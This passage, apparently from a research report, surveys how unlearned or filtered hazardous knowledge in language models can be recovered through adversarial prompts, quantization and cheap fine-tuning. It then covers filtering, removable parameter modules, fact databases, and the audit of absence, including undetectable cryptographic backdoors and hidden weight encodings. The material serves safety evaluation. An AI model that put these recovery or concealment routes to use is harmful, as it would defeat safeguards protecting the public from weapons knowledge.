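Prompts alone can also recover much of the knowledge that a model seems to have lost. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned facts about fictitious authors and then unlearned them. Several unlearning methods scored above 0.91 on Forget Quality, which is high when a model's outputs resemble those of a model that never saw the facts. Adversarial prompts still extracted targeted information in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for the model with no unlearning. An attempt counted as successful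 if a grading model gave the answer a leakage score above 0.2. That threshold is low, so the comparison with 87.5% is more informative than the percentages themselves. The proper baseline would be the rate for a model that had never learned the facts.

### Recovery through rounding

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, can bring back suppressed knowledge without any attack. Rounding adds no knowledge, so if a model answers more questions correctly afterward, it already had the answers stored. Many people run open-weight models in rounded form, so they could recover suppressed knowledge by accident.

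Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, used quantization as one of three ways to recover unlearned knowledge and found existing unlearning methods vulnerable to recovery in general. They give the usual explanation for why quantization can recover knowledge, which is that developers keep the weight changes small to protect the rest of the model, and quantization rounds away changes smaller than its step.

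For example, 4 bits allow 16 values. If these are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.0320 rounds to 0.03. If unlearning moves the weight to 0.0325, it still rounds to 0.03. The change of 0.0005 is a twentieth of a step, so only about one in 20 weights changed by this amount would round to a different value. With 8 bits, 256 values cover the same range, so the steps are about 17 times smaller and most of these weights would round to a different value.

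This explanation is probably incomplete. The few weights that cross a boundary move by a full step, so the average change over many weights is about the same as before rounding. But rounding certainly replaces a precise pattern of small changes with a rough one, and unlearning may depend on the precise pattern. Larger changes would survive rounding better, but they would also do more damage to knowledge the developer wants to keep.

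### Indirect questions and other languages

Qian and colleagues also tested whether models that failed direct questions could use the same facts in reasoning. One of their questions asks on which continent a man named Louis Joseph held citizenship. A model has to know that he was French to work out the answer, but the question doesn't mention France. They measured forgetting as

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

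so 100% means that the model lost everything it could answer.

In one 8-billion-parameter model, a method that subtracts a calculated difference from the weights scored 59% on direct questions and 63.5% on questions that chained two facts, but only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false conclusion. Another method, RMU, was instead weak on direct questions, scoring 22%, but scored 88% on questions that combined two conditions. An auditor who used only one form of question could therefore get a high or low score depending on the form.

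A correct answer to an indirect question doesn't prove that the fact survived. A model that had lost Louis Joseph's nationality might still guess from his name that he came from Europe. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related knowledge can be enough to infer a fact that looks erased, even when the model holds that knowledge only weakly.

The language of the question can also make a difference. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearning in one language often carries over to closely related languages, but can be much weaker in more distant languages or those with another script. Unlearning in language A could also affect language B more than the reverse.

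### Refusals that leave multiple-choice scores unchanged

Some methods produce the opposite pattern from RMU: models mostly stop giving open answers, but their multiple-choice scores hardly change. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, applies a capped form of gradient ascent to the last quarter of a model's layers. This reduced one 4-billion-parameter model's compliance with hazardous requests from 17.9% to 1.5%, but its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%.

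The training text contained no refusals. Only models that already refused some requests began to refuse more, and a model that had complied with almost everything continued to do so. Making the technical text less probable apparently left existing refusals as the most likely reply. According to the paper, the method mostly steers the model's output and doesn't erase the facts, so someone who had narrowed a problem down to a few options could still use the model to choose between them.

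The paper also reports that accuracy on hazardous questions did not recover during 100 steps of retraining. This is weak evidence that the drop is durable, because accuracy had fallen by just over one percentage point, or about 24 of 1,987 questions, so there was almost nothing to recover.

### Traces in the probability of a statement

Facts can leave traces even when a model fails every question about them. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training simply repeated each fact, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts by the end.

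For each fact, the team tracked the log-probability of one sentence stating it, on a scale from 0 (before the model learned the fact) to 1 (immediately after). In the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, counting repeated runs separately, the median value on this scale was still 0.69. Many of the wrong answers contained a fact the model had learned later, which suggests that newer facts were interfering with older ones.

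The scale is logarithmic, so 69% of the gain is much less than 69% of the probability. If learning a fact made the sentence a million times as probable, keeping 69% of the logarithmic gain would leave it about 14,000 times as probable as at the start. That is a clear trace of the fact, but the sentence is still about 70 times less probable than at its peak.

O'Neill and colleagues studied forgetting through later training, not deliberate unlearning, and measured only one sentence per fact. Some of the gain might also reflect the model adapting to short statements of this kind. The result is a good reason not to treat a model's failure to answer questions as proof of erasure, but by itself it doesn't show that the facts were still usable or that anyone could recover the answers.

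### When retraining could have taught the facts

Many retraining tests are less strict than Deeb and Roger's and use text that contains or implies some of the answers, so the model might have learned those answers during the test. Auditors can use measurements of how much an adapter can store to work out when this could explain the result.

Attackers and evaluators often retrain a model with LoRA adapters, which keep the original weights fixed. For each chosen weight matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. An adapter of rank *r* for a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns has *r*(*m* + *n*) parameters. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix therefore has 8,192 parameters, while the matrix has 16.8 million.

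*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* used random strings, as Morris and colleagues had done, and measured between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per adapter parameter on a small model. Training all of the same model's weights stored 3.95 bits per parameter. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter on feed-forward layers and 2.03 on attention layers. Storage per parameter rose with rank here, whereas Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026), a company blog post, reports that it falls. The highest measured figure is therefore the safe one to use for an upper limit.

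Retraining can't add more information about the tested facts than the retraining text contains, or more than the adapter can hold. On average over randomly chosen facts, this gives

bits stored before ≥ bits shown after − min(bits supplied, adapter capacity)

In Deeb and Roger's test the bits supplied are zero, so everything the model shows afterwards was stored before, however large the adapter is.

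If the retraining text includes the answers to all 1,987 WMDP cybersecurity questions, a perfect score after retraining would not show what the model knew before, because even a rank-1 adapter could store the answers. Each answer is one of four options and takes 2 bits, so together they take 3,974 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters has 1.15 million parameters and, at 2 bits each, can hold 2.3 million bits, almost 600 times the space the answers take up.

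The limit is useful when the body of knowledge is large and the adapter is small. The attributes of 100,000 invented people contain 4.76 million bits. If a model recalls them all after retraining with an adapter of 100,000 parameters, the adapter can account for at most 340,000 bits, even at 3.4 bits per parameter. At least 93% of the information must already have been in the model, even though the retraining text contained every fact.

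Short retraining teaches less than these limits allow. The adapters stored the most after 256,000 training steps, and 14% to 34% less after 16,000 steps. Some retraining tests last only 100 steps. An evaluator can get a tighter estimate of how much the retraining could teach by giving the same retraining to a similar model that never learned the facts. Only recovery beyond what that model learns is evidence of stored knowledge. Such models are expensive to produce for real hazards.

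The form of retraining also affects how much new information a model learns. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* compared training on written answers with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it produces itself. When the training data contained random two-digit secrets, the model stored 92% of the secret bits from written answers and none from reinforcement learning. It almost never guessed a secret, so it never received a reward for one. An evaluator could use this by rewarding correct answers to open-ended questions without showing them to the model. Recovered knowledge would then be harder to explain as new learning, as long as the answers were too specific to guess by luck. Multiple-choice questions would not work, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time and can learn from those rewards.

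## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights, or in a separate part

Unlearning starts with a model whose weights already mix hazardous knowledge with everything else. Developers can avoid this by leaving hazardous documents out of the training data, by steering what the model learns from those documents into a few parameters and then deleting those parameters, or by keeping facts in a database that the model consults. Each design reduces the need to search the weights but gives the auditor something else to check.

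### Filtering text about biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The first stage of their filter searched for technical terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazard-related biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained few enough of these terms to be kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier identified which of the remaining documents to drop. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

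The team compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught, 8.42% of those in the main training phase. The weak filter did the same in that phase but used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, where it dropped about 5% of documents instead of 9%.

Before testing the models, O'Brien and colleagues removed WMDP biology questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the full set, always picking the longest option scores 46%. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored at about chance level. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to scramble a model's activity on hazardous text.

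The filtered models did much better when the team tried to undo the safeguards by training further on the 24,453 documents. This attack went through the documents twice, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as existing safeguards added after the initial training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge and filtering prevents it from forming.

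Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the text can also read it without a model. That is a good answer for single facts, but a weaker one for tasks that require combining dozens of papers, where the model's general skills could save a novice a lot of work.

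### Filtering protein and genome data

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared models trained on all the data with models trained without viral proteins. The broadest filter, which also covered close relatives of viral proteins, removed 4.8% of the sequences.

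Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. One test scored how well a model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124. Most of this loss came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the team could be confident of any loss on this test.

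Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or $47 to $79 of rented processor time. At the same prices, fine-tuning a model with 650 million parameters would have cost about $15.

Some of the loss was recoverable without any viral data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning was still clearly better.

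The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. According to Maiwald and colleagues, other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much the filter had reduced the model's abilities or how much of that loss the fine-tuning reversed. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson summarise BioRiskEval, a separate study of filtering in open-weight biology models like Evo 2. As their title suggests, they also see limits to filtering as a safeguard.

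### Comparing the two attacks

The two teams used similar amounts of computation, even though resisting 300 million tokens of training sounds very different from giving way for $80. The figures below assume that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. The cost of the attack on the text model is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate for a single run.

| | O'Brien and colleagues (text) | Maiwald and colleagues (proteins, largest model) |
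|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Original training tokens | 550 billion | 315 billion |
| Tokens in the attack | 305 million | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion |
| Computation in the attack | About 13 exaFLOPs | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |
| Share of original computation | 0.06% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Cost of the attack | About $50 | $47 to $79 |

The numbers measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues reported how much training they had tested their models against, while Maiwald and colleagues reported how much it took to match an unfiltered model. The protein team infers from the text result that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse that filter for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands.

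The attackers also had different data. They trained the protein models on the withheld sequences themselves, most of which are in public databases. They trained the text models on 24,453 documents to replace the withheld twelfth of a web-sized collection. O'Brien and colleagues expect that a real attacker's main obstacle would be assembling good hazardous text, which could require tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Neither team's cost estimate includes finding the data.

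The tests may matter as much as the data. A protein model can improve its average score by learning patterns shared by a whole viral family, whereas a language model needs particular facts to answer questions. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored only about half their capacity after 100 exposures to each fact, and two passes over a set of papers will give many facts far fewer exposures than that. Size could also have contributed, because recovery took more compute as the protein models grew, and the text model was more than twice the size of the largest one.

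An attacker also gains something different from fine-tuning each kind of model. Someone who fine-tunes a language model on hazardous papers already has the papers, and could have read them or put them in the prompt. A person learns very little from reading a list of viral sequences, but a model trained on the list can make predictions that no reader could. Filtering text therefore mainly hinders people who don't have the information, while filtering sequences works only as long as the sequences are hard to obtain. For this reason, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data or the models.

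### The dispute about frontier models

All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the case for filtering at larger scales rests on a trend in which filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subject as size increases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could remove a medical sentence from a history article and keep the rest. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30. The gap widened with size under both methods. Roland, Cubuktepe and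 colleagues (2026) found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, and the protein models also showed it.

Filtered models can still improve as they get larger, even while the gap between them and unfiltered models grows. From the smallest protein model to the largest, scores for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, about a third as much. If some level of ability is dangerous, a large enough filtered model might still reach it.

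Companies have had mixed results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. On a test of harmful capabilities, this reduced the model's margin above random guessing by 33%, without reducing beneficial capabilities. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy could fall from 40% to 35%, for example.

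A member of Anthropic's safeguards staff has since given a less favourable account of the company's filtering for chemical and biological weapons. They said that narrow filters had little effect on the models' abilities, and that a filter broad enough to work would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Models that search the web could also look up what they had not learned. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that outsiders can't judge this without details of the filters and tests, and that in their own work, replacing the dropped documents with ordinary biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

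Other companies publish even less. In its model card for an open-weight model, OpenAI reports filtering the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had explained precisely what it filtered, how much it removed or how it checked the result. The favourable evidence therefore comes mostly from small models that anyone can examine, while the unfavourable evidence comes mostly from larger models that outsiders can't examine.

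The objection about web search is strong for closed models, whose developers need classifiers for that case anyway. It is weaker for open-weight models, where a filter may be the only safeguard left, even if it only forces the attacker to find the missing material.

Larger models may also learn from what a filter misses. Suppose 10,000 documents in a training set of 15 trillion tokens mention a hazardous fact once each, and a filter catches 99% of them, leaving 100 mentions. The rough extrapolation from Gu and colleagues' experiments suggested that a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 700 mentions to learn a fact, but a model ten times larger would need only about 50. The same filter could therefore keep the fact out of the smaller model but not the larger one.

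A different worry is that a model has to know a subject to recognise requests it should refuse, as seems true for toxic language. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. Document filtering worked badly because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure to bad examples matters for general tendencies, such as being abusive, but not for precise scientific facts.

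Filtering takes little compute, but each version of a model with different permitted knowledge needs its own training run. Much of an auditor's work shifts from the weights to the training data. The auditor needs to know what the filter removed, what it let through and how well it detects hazardous material, and usually only the developer has the records that show this.

### Collecting hazardous knowledge in removable parameters

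No filter catches everything, and the price of catching more is losing useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, give the example of a classifier that found 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. They developed selective gradient masking to reduce the harm from documents that a filter misses. (Wybitul and colleagues later used it to vary entanglement.) It works as follows:

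1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject.
2. A classifier sorts the training text into hazardous, harmless and unlabelled. The unlabelled group contains anything the classifier is unsure about.
3. On hazardous text, the whole model makes the predictions, and the training program calculates an adjustment for every parameter as usual. It then sets the adjustments outside the reserved part to zero, so only the reserved part learns.
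4. On harmless text, the program switches the reserved part off, so the other parameters learn to work without it.
5. On unlabelled text, the whole model trains normally.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

In step 5, unlabelled hazardous text can change any parameter, including those outside the reserved part, but in practice most of what the model learns from it seems to end up in the reserved part. Once labelled examples have trained that part on the subject, similar text without a label mainly changes the same parameters, an effect researchers call absorption.

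Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

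Spanish is easy to tell apart from English. For a harder case, the team trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and used selective gradient masking to remove biology, relying on labels from Wikipedia's own imperfect classifier. They compared this with two filters, a weak one that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Selective gradient masking made the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the model did better than with the strict filter but worse than with the weak one.

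The team then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

This suggests that little biology had leaked into the remaining parameters. Masking withstood retraining much longer than unlearning did, but no longer than strict filtering. It also made training on general text about 5% to 6% less efficient. The masked model's slightly worse general performance may explain part of its small lead over the weak filter, since the lead disappeared late in retraining when the team compared it with a filtered model whose general performance was equally low.

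Roland and colleagues built a related system called GRAM, which adds a removable module for each subject. They trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Training five separately filtered models takes five times as much computation as training one GRAM model. A company could give vetted virologists the virology module and leave it out for everyone else.

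With accurate labels, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering. When half of the labels were missing, GRAM did much better. With its modules off, the model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. A model gets much of its ability to predict virology papers from learning English and general science, which helps explain why even GRAM's figure was as high as 60%.

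Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against a much weaker attack than the one O'Brien and colleagues used on the *Deep Ignorance* models. They retrained it on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 600 times fewer. They say an attacker with more data should expect to recover some of the removed knowledge. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's article about the same research, says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

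Each module probably has enough capacity to store what it learns. In the 800-million-parameter model, a module has 49 million parameters, which can hold about 98 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. It learned from roughly 40 million tokens of text, so it has room for more than 2 bits per token, well above Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of under 0.7 bits of knowledge per word in Wikipedia and textbooks. Deciding which dual-use material belongs in the module is a harder problem than capacity.

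An auditor of such a model knows where the labelled knowledge went and can easily check that the released file doesn't contain those parameters. The auditor still has to test whether the subject leaked into the shared parameters, using the same retraining tests as for any other model. The auditor would also want to see the labels, since text wrongly marked as harmless trains only the parameters that stay in the released model.

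### Keeping facts in a database

Limited-memory language models keep facts outside the weights from the start. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, describe the most recent design. Annotation software marks the facts in the training text, such as "Paris" in "the capital of France is Paris". The training loss is

loss = −Σ log *p*(next word | earlier words)

where the sum leaves out all words inside marked facts. The model therefore gains nothing by memorizing "Paris". It learns instead to produce a special token at the point where it needs a fact. When it does so in use, the system searches a database of marked facts for the closest match, inserts the result into the text and lets the model continue.

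This lets a small model answer questions about far more facts than it could store. A model with 360 million parameters could use a database of 2.2 billion entries, about six per parameter. Feldman and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary one of the same size trained on the same text, then switched off the first model's access to the database.

| Test | Ordinary model (%) | With database (%) | Database switched off (%) |
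|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (difficult short questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| PopQA (less famous subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude that the knowledge has moved out of the weights. Much of it seems to have, but with the database off, the model still did almost as well as the ordinary one on PopQA and completed a third of the T-REx statements. Some of these answers may be good guesses. The model could also have learned some facts indirectly, because it still reads the marked words and uses them to predict what follows. Similarly, Rathi and Radford found that restoring medical knowledge took roughly four times as much retraining when they had hidden the medical tokens completely as when the model had read the tokens without learning to predict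 them.

Deleting a fact from such a system means deleting its database entries. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether this works on an earlier limited-memory model with 382 million parameters. They asked each question with the database intact, with the fact and all its known aliases deleted, and with the fact deleted and the lookup disabled. A correct answer in the last case must come from the weights. If the model is right after the deletion only when the lookup is on, it must have rebuilt the answer from other entries. The audit covered 12,228 combinations of fact, question wording and database, so there were far fewer distinct facts.

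The weights returned the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 13 times. Retrieval was the bigger problem, with 0.7% of answers surviving deletion in the database released with the model and 13.6% in databases that the team had filled with paraphrases. After the team deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, for example, the model could still find Washington, D.C. in an entry about the seat of government. With the paraphrase-filled databases intact, the model answered only about 33% of questions correctly, so deletion left roughly two fifths of its original accuracy.

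Both figures depend on the set-up. The disabled lookup returned "unknown", which may have made the model less likely to give an answer stored in its weights. Feldman and colleagues instead stopped their models from attempting a lookup, which may help explain why they found more knowledge in the weights. Raeesi and Roed also did not check for suppressed facts by retraining the model. The retrieval figure might be lower under stricter settings, because the system returned the nearest database entry even when it was not a close match.

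The design requires annotating all the training text and storing a very large database, and each lookup adds a step to the answer. It has been tried only on small models. It suits facts that fit in a short phrase better than procedures, because the skill of planning a task or fixing mistakes stays in the weights. A developer could release the weights and withhold hazardous entries, but anyone with the missing documents could add them to their own database, much as the attackers in *Deep Ignorance* put abstracts in the prompt.

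An auditor can read a database directly, which nobody can do with weights. But searching it for the name of a hazardous substance would not be enough, because the system could still reconstruct a dangerous answer from harmless-looking entries. The auditor would have to delete the known dangerous entries, question the complete system again and trace any dangerous answers it still gives to the entries they came from.

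## What it would take to certify that knowledge is absent

Filters, removable parameters and databases each give a developer some reason to think a model lacks hazardous knowledge. An auditor who certifies the absence has to vouch for it to people who can't check for themselves, so the auditor needs to define "absent" and decide what evidence would support the claim.

### Five grades of absence

The grades run roughly from the easiest to show to the hardest.

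| Grade | What the auditor has to show | A model that passes this grade and fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated when asked | Ordinary questions don't bring the knowledge out | A model that refuses to answer until someone trains the refusals away |
| Not recoverable by strong testing | Adversarial prompts, probes and retraining on other facts don't bring it out either | A model that answers only after a secret password |
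| Not stored | The weights hold no information about it | A model that has no record of where a person works but knows the employer and its headquarters |
| Not inferable from what remains | The model can't work it out from anything else it knows | A model that never saw a person's birth date but can use it once a prompt supplies it |
| Not cheaply regained | Supplying the knowledge again would cost more than an attacker can afford | |

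A model can appear to lack dangerous knowledge when it is released, then show it after further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave long-form questions about biological threats to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts score about 20%. After further training that rewarded compliance and gave it practice on biology tasks, it scored higher than the experts. The team attributes its gains in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability.

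Wei and colleagues warn of a similar gap in biology models trained on filtered data. Knowledge the filter was meant to exclude may persist in a model's hidden layers, where fine-tuning or probing can recover it.

Almost every model fails the last grade for any single fact, because one sentence in a prompt can supply that fact. The grade is more useful for large bodies of knowledge that an attacker would struggle to assemble. Protein models trained on filtered data can still fail it, and *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls such filtering "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Papers proposing safeguards added after training often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the best result that has held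 up when other teams attacked the model is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps.

The grades don't strictly rank models by safety. A model that stores a manual no attacker can extract would fail "not stored", but it would still be safer than a model that never held the manual but could learn it for $50.

### Counting bits

Counting bits can prove that a text is absent from a model if the model is small enough. The 25,000-word manual from the earlier illustration contains about 150,000 bits. A file of 9,000 parameters at 16 bits each has room for only 144,000, so it can't hold the manual word for word unless someone has written the text into the program that runs the model. At 3.94 bits per parameter, the highest rate that Morris and colleagues measured in a 16-bit model, a trained model would need about 38,000 parameters to store the manual, and a model that small can't hold a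 conversation.

The argument is more useful for add-ons. Suppose an auditor has cleared a model and now receives a rank-1 adapter with 8,192 parameters. At 16 bits each, these take up about 131,000 bits, so the adapter can't have added the whole manual. It could still hold the manual's content without the wording, which might take fewer than 17,000 bits, or unlock something the auditor missed in the original model.

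For larger models, an auditor might try to show that other information has filled the model's capacity. The auditor could train a model with 7 billion parameters on harmless data of known information content until it can hold no more, then use the loss to calculate how many bits of that data it has stored. If that equaled the model's full capacity of 14 billion bits, the model would have no room left for dangerous knowledge.

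A measurement error of 5% would leave 700 million bits unaccounted for, enough to hold over 4,000 manuals. To rule out a single manual, the auditor would need to know both the capacity and the amount stored to within about one part in 93,000.

The estimate of 14 billion bits also covers only what ordinary training stores. The file contains 7 billion × 16 = 112 billion bits. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits barely affected Allen-Zhu and Li's models, so roughly half of the file is spare. A dishonest developer could write the manual into the last digits of 150,000 parameters without noticeably changing the model's answers. The model couldn't recite that copy, but anyone who downloaded the file and knew where to look could read it.

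Even a perfect measurement would have little practical use, because a model full of known filler has no room for what people want from it.

### Sampling answers

An auditor can also ask many questions and count the right answers. If the model has a probability *p* of answering correctly each time, the chance of no correct answers in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

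*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model gets none of 300 questions right, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true rate of correct answers is below about 1%. The questions have to be open-ended, so that guesses rarely succeed.

The bound applies only to the pool from which the auditor drew the questions, so it doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought to include. Rewordings of one question don't count as independent trials. The model may also know a few dangerous facts even when the rate is low. If the pool contains 1,000 facts and the model knows five of them, 100 random questions will miss all five about 60% of the time.

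An attacker may be able to keep trying until something works. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They think this number of attempts could be feasible for someone privately searching open-source code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. In biology, each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work, so a low success rate offers more protection.

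The auditor also needs to know the right answers, because asking a model whether it knows something gives misleading results. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested models from four families and found that their stated confidence was higher when they were making things up. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored 0.28 to 0.36 as a guide to accuracy.

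Mason and Anand also prove, under stated assumptions, that someone who sees only text can't reliably tell real knowledge from plausible invention when checking the answer takes more resources than they have. In one of their examples, a model asked about a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto would give the same reply whether or not the study exists. A measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words did better, at 0.757, but still left many errors. An auditor with an answer key avoids this problem, but some hazards are so new or so secret that the auditor has no key.

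### Reading the weights

If questions can't establish that knowledge is absent, an auditor could try to prove it from the model's parameters. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the parameters can't prove one common meaning of absence, which is that the model has never learned from a particular document or has fully unlearned it.

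At each step of training, the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average. Suppose two examples would change a certain weight by +3 and −1, for an average of +1. Two other examples with changes of +2 and 0 give the same average, so you can't tell from the new weight alone which pair produced it. In a real model, billions of weights have to match at once, but Thudi and colleagues found replacement batches that came very close to the original updates in standard models and datasets. They call this replacement forging.

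Training can produce the same final weights from a dataset that includes a document and from one that doesn't. If unlearning is defined by the weights, the same model counts as both having learned the document and never having seen it, and a developer could claim to have removed the document without changing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can only be defined by the procedure used, and that outsiders have to be able to audit that procedure.

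This result matters more for privacy than for hazards. A person who asks a company to delete her medical record wants to know whether the company trained a model on it, while an auditor worried about weapons wants to know what the model can do. Models with identical weights can do the same things, however they were trained. Forging shows that an auditor can't tell from the weights which documents went into them, but it doesn't show that the weights can contain dangerous knowledge the auditor can't detect.

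Cryptography gives a better reason for that worry. A backdoor is a hidden condition that changes a model's behaviour when an input meets it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, builds one from a digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally until an input carries a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can detect the backdoor by trying inputs. The paper deals with classifiers, but if the method carries over to language models, a model could reveal a dangerous manual only to people with the key and answer everyone else as if it had never seen the manual. A sampling test would then miss the manual, however many questions the auditor asked.

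That version hides the backdoor only from people who test the model from outside. An auditor with the weights might notice the machinery that checks signatures, even without being able to use it. The paper's second result covers this case. It shows that a dishonest trainer who follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, and controls only the random numbers, can plant a backdoor that someone with the weights and the training data can't detect. The proof covers specific algorithms that learn on top of randomly generated features, which is not how commercial language models are trained. The result rules out a general method for proving that any given model is clean, but it doesn't show that anyone can hide a manual this well in an ordinary chatbot.

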